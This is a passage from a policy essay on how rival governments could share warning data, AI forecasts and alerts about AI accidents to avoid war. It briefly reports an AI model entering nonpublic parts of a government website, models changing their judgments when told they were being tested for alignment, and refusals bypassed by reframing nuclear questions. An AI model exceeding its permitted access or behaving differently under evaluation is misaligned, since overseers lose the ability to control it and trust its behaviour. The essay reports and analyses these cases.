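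Sharing can also reassure the side that sends the data. In the earlier example of two countries that fear a first strike, A would strike if it put the chance of an attack by B at 20% or more. A 15% chance of a deliberate attack and a 10% chance of one caused by a false alarm together passed that threshold. If A can correct most of B's false alarms by sharing its data, and so cut the 10% to 3%, the total falls to 17.6% and A waits. If B had secretly bought a better radar instead, A would still have a reason to strike.

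A also has to know that its correction arrived. If it sends a message over an unreliable line, it needs a confirmation from B, but B can't be sure that the confirmation got through, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and officers who sit in the same room and look at the same screen don't have it.

### What rivals have shared so far

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline that carries messages between leaders but not warning data. The Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two countries communicated. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington had depended on a messenger to carry its telegrams to the Western Union office.

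In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notifications, such as the date and place of a planned missile test. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and both sides soon stopped most of the notifications it required. But they said they would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and notified the United States through the centers about 30 minutes beforehand, even though the United States was arming Ukraine.

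The two countries first shared live warning data because they feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the end of 1999, which was known as the Year 2000 problem. Russia broke off talks about a joint center in spring 1999 because NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, but signed an agreement in September. Russian and American officers then monitored American missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado over the turn of the millennium. SpaceDaily reported that the United States also promised to tell the Russians about other alarming events, such as airspace violations caused by computer errors. No serious false alarm occurred to test the center, which closed as planned in January 2000.

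A permanent version was supposed to follow in Moscow. On June 4, 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to create the Joint Data Exchange Center, which the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called the first permanent joint operation involving American and Russian military personnel. Officers from both countries would run it with equal authority, exchange data on missile and space rocket launches, and try to clear up anything ambiguous.

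The center never opened. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000) required the two countries to split the costs equally but left taxes and customs duties for later. It also banned construction until they had agreed who would be liable for any damage. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reports that Admiral James Ellis named cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues. Two governments that badly wanted a center could probably have settled these questions, so the delay may also reflect a lack of interest. In 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to revive the plan, but nothing came of it.

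The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. The United States left in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting some flights and of photographing infrastructure it might later attack. Russia left in December 2021 because it feared America's allies would give Washington their photographs of Russia. The other members kept the treaty going.

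The organization that monitors the 1996 nuclear test ban has done better, even though the treaty has never entered into force. More than 300 stations and laboratories around the world listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Member states receive the raw data and a list of events that analysts in Vienna have found in it, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

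| Arrangement | What governments shared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed 1987 | Notifications | Russia still used them in 2024 |
| Colorado center, 1999–2000 | Processed warning data | Closed on schedule |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, agreed 2000 | Processed launch data | Never opened |
| Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002 | Photographs | The US and Russia left |
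| Test-ban monitoring network | Raw data and lists of events | Still running |

Notifications survived hostility between the two countries best. They take little effort to send, contain only what the sender chooses to reveal, and protect the sender, since a country launching a missile doesn't want a nuclear rival to mistake the launch for an attack. Raw data sharing survived in the test-ban network, perhaps because the network has so many members that no single country can end it by leaving. With only five cases, this pattern is only suggestive.

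None of the five passed on judgments about what a government or group was planning, but rivals have sometimes done so privately. In December 2017, Putin thanked President Donald Trump for a CIA warning that had helped Russia stop a terrorist attack in St. Petersburg. In March 2024, with relations far worse, the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city.

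### Sharing without giving too much away

Governments worry that shared data will expose its source. A precise report of a missile launch can reveal how good a satellite is and where it was looking. To avoid this, the Joint Data Exchange Center would have shared processed data without naming the sensor that collected it. For a missile, each side would have reported the time, the general type, the direction, and the areas of launch and expected impact. *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2000) noted that some data might also be degraded or limited for security. But the more a government processes its data, the harder it is for the rival to check.

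Checking shared data matters because a partner might lie. Suppose Russia's system reports an American attack, and Russian officers think there is a 5% chance that the alarm is real. They look at the American data, which shows no launch. The data would almost certainly show this if the alarm were false, but it would also show this if the United States were attacking and could falsify its data, so the chance of an attack is still about 5%. If the United States could get away with faking the data only one time in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

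Shared data can therefore calm a frightened government only if the data would be hard for an attacker to fake. Open Skies members inspected one another's cameras before using them, and the test-ban network's stations digitally sign their data so that users can detect tampering. A country can still switch its stations off. Several Russian stations stopped sending data in August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia, but the network had already recorded the explosion. Sensors in other countries make an event harder to hide, so a country gains less by trying.

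AI makes this problem harder, because a government can't inspect a model as easily as a camera. The two sides could examine a model's code and training data together, keep identical copies, and run them on agreed inputs, such as commercial satellite images. Each could then confirm that the other got the same answer. But no inspection could yet rule out a hidden bias in the model, especially one that appeared only in a crisis. It might be safer to share the sensor data and let each side analyze it with its own model. If the models disagreed, officers could look for the reason instead of trusting a shared model's answer.

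Shared data can also reveal blind spots. If Russia launched 100 rockets and the United States reported seeing 97, Russia could study the other three and learn how to avoid detection. The United States could make this harder by randomly withholding 10% of its reports on launches that posed no danger. About ten of the 97 reports would then be missing too, so only about a quarter of the gaps would be real failures. Russia could still find a blind spot by repeating the same kind of launch, since the chance of the United States randomly withholding three reports in a row is 0.1%. A simpler solution is for the launching country to announce each launch in advance, as in the 1988 agreement, because the announcement reveals nothing about what the other side can see.

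Finally, if a joint center failed to report a real attack, each government might blame it, or blame its own officers for trusting it. Leaders who expect this may refuse to join. The center's rules could state that the lack of a warning should never be taken as assurance that there is no attack, and each country could keep its own warning system. If the center left judgments to governments, as the test-ban organization does, they would have less reason to blame it, but the center couldn't settle disagreements about what the data shows.

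### An AI forecaster that both sides trust

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) suggests that AI forecasters with strong records could "align expectations between parties". In the earlier dispute over a province worth 100, A believed it had an 80% chance of winning a war and B thought the odds were even, so they fought. If a shared forecast of 60% persuaded each side to move halfway toward it, A would believe 70% and demand at least 60, while B would put A's chance at 55% and offer up to 65. They could then make a deal, even though neither fully believed the forecast. A deal becomes possible once both sides have moved a third of the way to the forecast.

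However, both sides would have a reason to manipulate a forecast that influences the deal. If both fully trusted the forecast, raising it by 10 points would raise A's minimum demand by 10. Each side would want to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths in whatever it told the system. A forecaster that used only public information would be harder to manipulate, but it could resolve only disagreements about facts that both sides can already see.

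Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also propose AI systems that would process both sides' secrets confidentially, or inspect weapons without leaking what they saw. Such a system could tell both governments whether a treaty limit had been broken and nothing else. Even short answers can leak a lot if a government can ask many questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among a million. The two sides would need to agree on the questions beforehand, and they would still need a way to check what each had told the system.

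It isn't clear who could build a forecaster that both Washington and Beijing would trust. A public record of its accuracy on thousands of questions would help, but a model could be right on all of them and still be biased toward its maker's country in a crisis. Running one American and one Chinese system on the same questions might be more realistic. Where their forecasts matched, both governments would have a reason to take the result seriously.

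Joint assessments of AI risk are easier because scientists can base them on published research. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised on the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries could coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Neither country would gain from misleading the other about such dangers, so each would have less reason to distrust the other's warnings.

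### Alerts about AI accidents

A country whose AI system does something dangerous by accident may need to warn its rivals quickly, or they might mistake the accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal company exercise, an OpenAI model got into nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if a model had done the same to a Chinese military network during a crisis, China might have suspected the American government.

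On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the meeting, said the participants had committed to sharing alerts better after serious incidents. The declaration's text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is weaker. It calls rapid alert systems essential and commits the signatories in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but it only recognizes the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It sets no deadline and doesn't define a serious incident.

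The Paris Call's list of signatories grew after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, including France and Canada, and the Dutch version added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Russia isn't on either list. The Call could help its signatories warn one another, but it doesn't connect the rivals most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

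After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Bessent said the AI channel should let either side quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

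As of mid-November, the two governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. A hostile government could also launch a cyberattack and use the channel to call it an accident. An alert would be more convincing if it included evidence that is hard to fake, such as technical logs or proof that the sender had shut the model down.

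On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the United States and China are still arguing over advanced chips. The United States and Russia have older nuclear channels but haven't announced a channel for AI incidents.

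### When sharing makes war more likely

A shared forecast can be dangerous if both sides learn from it that one of them is declining. The declining country may decide to fight before it gets weaker. Sharing adds a second danger because the rising country learns that its rival has seen the forecast.

For example, B may know that it will soon overtake A but think there is only a 15% chance that A has noticed and will attack. If B would strike first only when that chance is above 20%, it waits. If a joint center then publishes a forecast of A's decline, B knows that A has seen it, and B's estimate may rise well above 20%. A may expect this and attack even sooner. If each side had kept its own forecast private, both might have waited.

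A joint assessment of AI could have the same effect if it predicted when one country would gain a decisive lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China currently seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, but that a single clear threshold could change this. A forecast that both governments trusted might create such a threshold by naming a year, even if AI progressed gradually. The essay recommends that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, though it acknowledges that such promises wouldn't remove all their fears.

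Sharing can also harm countries outside the arrangement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help small groups gain power at everyone else's expense. If two great powers agreed on a forecast that their neighbors couldn't resist them, they might find it easier to divide those neighbors than to fight each other. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland, and they invaded it the following month.

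Warnings about accidents and launches carry much less of this risk than forecasts of which side will be stronger. A notice that a rocket is carrying scientific instruments, or that an AI model has escaped its operators' control, gives the other side a reason not to attack without showing whether it would win a war.

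## What would make these tools favor prevention?

Sharing warnings helps most when neither government wants a war. But a safeguard that only corrects mistakes won't stop a leader who expects to gain from fighting.

### Giving several groups the same tools

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, which would make it harder for a leader to misrepresent a war's prospects. He also suggests a nonpartisan agency to review how the rest of the government uses AI. Groups with different politics could train their own systems and see whether the results agree.

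Wargames have been too expensive for most opposition parties. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says a typical American government game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and calls such games opaque. If AI made wargames cheap, a legislative committee could run its own.

Nobody has tested whether sharing these tools with the opposition would prevent wars. It should help when a leader has misjudged the odds, because the opposition could point out the mistake. It could also hinder a leader who wants a war but needs the legislature's support. But a dictator could keep the tools from everyone else.

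The case for wide access is weaker for systems that search for plans, since a faction plotting a coup could use one as easily as an opposition party could. In the example with 100 possible surprises, the attacker's options almost tripled at first as both sides improved. Developers could offer forecasts widely and reserve their strongest planning systems for vetted users. However, this would protect against small groups better than against presidents, because the vetted users would probably include the governments that can do the most damage.

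### Can AI companies restrain an army?

AI companies can also limit what their customers do, although some have loosened their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and when negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

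Anthropic challenged the government's action in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin found one designation unlawful and wrote that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing it. On September 25, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the contract dispute. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

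The Pentagon's concern is reasonable because officers need to know in advance whether a system will work. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company decide what an army may do. But any restriction strong enough to stop a reckless order will look like unreliability to the person who gave the order.

The Pentagon still had AI after the dispute. By September 10, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow and that the Pentagon was deploying advanced models tuned for military use. Contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) show close ties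 with three other suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Anthropic's two limits wouldn't have covered strategic foresight even if the Pentagon had accepted them. A president could ask a model which week would be best for an invasion, and the request would involve neither using an autonomous weapon nor spying on Americans. A law could bind every supplier at once, but Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes defense entirely.

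### Showing the forecast to other people

In the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the American and British governments published unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plans. They said Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war and was considering a pro-Russian politician to lead a new government in Kyiv.

The disclosures made Russia's excuses less believable and probably helped Western governments agree on heavy sanctions within days of the invasion. They didn't stop Putin, who already knew his own plans and had little to fear from Russian voters. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired Russian colonel, warned in a Moscow newspaper that Ukrainians would resist and that Russia wouldn't win quickly. He was right, but Russians had no practical way to hold Putin to account for ignoring the warning.

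Disclosure can restrain a leader who depends on public support. In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published their finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that this "tied my hands on the military side." He might not have attacked even without the finding, because the United States was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

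Publishing a country's poor prospects in a war can make a deal possible even when its leader has made no mistake. In the dispute over a province worth 100, war was worth 75 to A's leader, including a personal gain of 25, but B would give up no more than 70. If publication cut that personal gain to 15, war would be worth 65 and the two sides could make a deal.

Whether disclosure favors prevention depends on who controls it, because a leader who chooses what to publish can use it to win support for a risky action. In October 2002, the American government released a summary of its intelligence on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified version. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but reportedly only a handful did before voting to authorize war.

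A country could require in advance that certain committees see every major forecast. Finnveden suggests that people are more willing to support a new way of finding the truth before they learn that it contradicts them, so this rule would be easier to pass before a crisis than during one.

Some information should stay secret. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an AI system makes a defender worse off by trying to help. In one, the system can publicly reveal the defender's type, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none.

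Suppose half of all defenders are weak and half are strong, and the attacker's gains are as follows.

| | Against a weak defender | Against a strong defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Minor attack | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who can't tell strong defenders from weak ones chooses a minor attack. If an AI system announces which defenders are strong, those defenders are completely protected, but the attacker infers that the others are weak and launches a major attack on them. If half the defenders are weak, and a minor attack causes a loss of 2 and a major one a loss of 10, the average loss rises from 2 to 5. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* finds that the defender could avoid this harm if the system committed beforehand to revealing nothing. A sensible disclosure policy would therefore allow warnings about an attacker's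 plans but not assessments of the defender's strength.

### Can developers build only the safer tools?

Developers could also concentrate on tools that give warning, test a country's own plans and find settlements. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest developing helpful tools faster by collecting specialized data, designing tests for the right skills and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to them. A negotiation tool, for example, could search many possible agreements and estimate how different groups would react to each. A developer can start this work alone, whereas delaying a harmful tool may require a consensus.

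Armed forces already have reasons to pay for attack planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system assigned to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Fewer people have studied AI as an opponent that could expose a plan's flaws. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates one such opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

These uses are hard to separate inside a general-purpose model. Finnveden would like AI to become better at understanding the world relative to its ability to build new technology, partly because new technology could cause accidents. But he counts geopolitical strategy as understanding, which includes planning a war. If a model estimates that reinforcements would take 48 hours to reach a border post, the defender can see the need to move troops closer, but the attacker also learns how much time it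 has.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models it tested engaged when the decision was framed differently. A government that controls its own copy of a model could also retrain it.

The systems built around a model are easier to separate. A warning center needs data on a rival's forces, but not its own army's target lists or a link to the officers who assign weapons. If it has neither, a leader would have to involve another organization to turn a warning into an attack, which would give more people a chance to object. A determined leader could still order the two organizations to connect their systems.

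### How the advice reaches the leader

A leader who wants good advice also needs protection from staff who don't provide it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a simulated crisis, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. If a model recommends attacking in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs recommends it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Officers who favor an attack could show the leader only a run that did.

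An independent inspector could catch this if the system kept a permanent record of every run. The record would also show how many plans the staff had compared, which planners need to know to correct for the optimizer's curse.

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites an evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favored Western countries and disfavored Russia. Two models with that bias could agree because of it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn that shared models reduce the variety of views in a command, and that relying on AI can erode commanders' own judgment. Officials could write down their own estimates before seeing the system's, so that leaders would at least notice a disagreement.

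Every plan could also come with a written case for why it would fail. Israel tried something similar after the surprise attack of 1973, when its military intelligence service set up a unit to challenge the prevailing view. The head of that unit reportedly warned senior officials about the danger of an attack in the weeks before October 7, 2023, without effect. An AI system could easily write such a case for every plan, but leaders might learn to ignore it as routine.

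Finnveden proposes testing AI advice by having a team make a system's forecasts as subtly misleading as possible, then checking whether the people it advises notice. Such tests should resemble real staff work, because a model that seems cautious in an obvious safety test might be less cautious in a headquarters. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gave 20 models the same strategic facts with and without a statement that the purpose was to test their alignment. The statement changed the models' judgments about war and reduced the relative weight they gave to military and economic costs.

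### A safety case for AI wargames

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Matlin is concerned with open-ended games, where a model's words can determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

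Matlin names five ways these games can fail. The examples in the table illustrate how each might happen.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials present a choice they have already made as the result of a game |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can tell why the AI umpire ruled that a blockade succeeded |
| Role collapse | The model playing the enemy starts reasoning like the side that built it |
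| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire treats an ambiguous troop movement as an attack |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The enemy never tries anything unfamiliar |

Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't establish that a model is safe for this work. Open-ended games are useful now for stress-testing AI systems that might influence decisions, but passing such a test doesn't amount to a safety case.

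This is a sensible standard for peacetime planning, when a staff can wait for the evidence, but it is harder to apply in a crisis, when officials may turn to whatever tool is available. The standard also needs an auditor whom the leader can't easily dismiss. Even then, a leader who wants a war can skip the game, as Johnson in effect did by escalating in Vietnam despite SIGMA II's discouraging result.

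### Making an attack a bad bet

Good defenses don't require the attacker to accept advice. If a country scatters its aircraft, hardens its data centers and keeps a nuclear force that would survive a first strike, an accurate forecast will show the attacker that the plan is likely to fail or to bring unacceptable losses.

Iraq's behavior toward Kuwait offers a rough comparison. In July 1990, American satellites showed Iraqi forces gathering near the border, but the United States had few forces nearby and many officials thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Iraq invaded on August 2. When Iraqi troops moved toward Kuwait again in October 1994, the United States rushed in reinforcements and Iraq soon pulled back. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the reinforcements worked, because Iraq was much weaker by then and may not have intended to invade.

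Defenses don't always deter a leader who gains personally from war. In the dispute over the province, suppose A's leader gets 25 from fighting, whether or not A wins. If B's defenses cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, war is worth 40 − 10 + 25 = 55 to the leader. But B now expects to do better in a war too, so it will give up at most 50, and the two sides still can't reach a deal. To change that, B would have to make war more costly as well as harder for A to win.

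Lower odds of winning do help if the leader gains only from victory. Suppose victory is worth an extra 42 to the leader. At a 60% chance of winning, that adds about 25 on average. At 40%, it adds about 17, so the leader will accept 47, which is less than the 50 B will give up. Leaders who hope for a popular victory should therefore be easier to deter than those who benefit from the war itself, such as through emergency powers.

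Defenses are expensive, and a rival may mistake some of them for preparations to attack. Long-range missiles can defend a country by threatening retaliation, but bunkers, spare runways and stockpiled vaccines protect it while alarming rivals much less. Vaccines and similar protections also work against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill people and might not have feared punishment.

### Which measures need the leader's cooperation?

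The table ranks the measures from least to most dependent on the goodwill of the leader they are supposed to restrain.

| Measure | What it needs from that leader | Against a leader who misjudges the gamble | Against a leader who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and defenses | Nothing | Helps if the leader can see them | Helps if they raise the cost or deny a victory the leader needs |
| Disclosure | Nothing if other governments publish; otherwise, respect for disclosure laws | Can correct the mistake | Helps if the leader needs public or allied support |
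| Access rules | Tolerance of rival users, or a lack of other suppliers | Lets others point out the mistake | Helps against small groups more than against governments |
| Separate warning and attack systems | Willingness to keep them apart | Helps | Mostly causes delay |
| Better ways of giving advice | Willingness to listen | Helps most | Hardly helps |

A measure's ranking can depend on the law. If a legislature controls money for war and refuses to release it without seeing the recorded forecasts, the leader can't simply ignore the record. But this works only while the leader obeys the legislature, whereas a country with good defenses doesn't have to rely on a rival's leader obeying the law.
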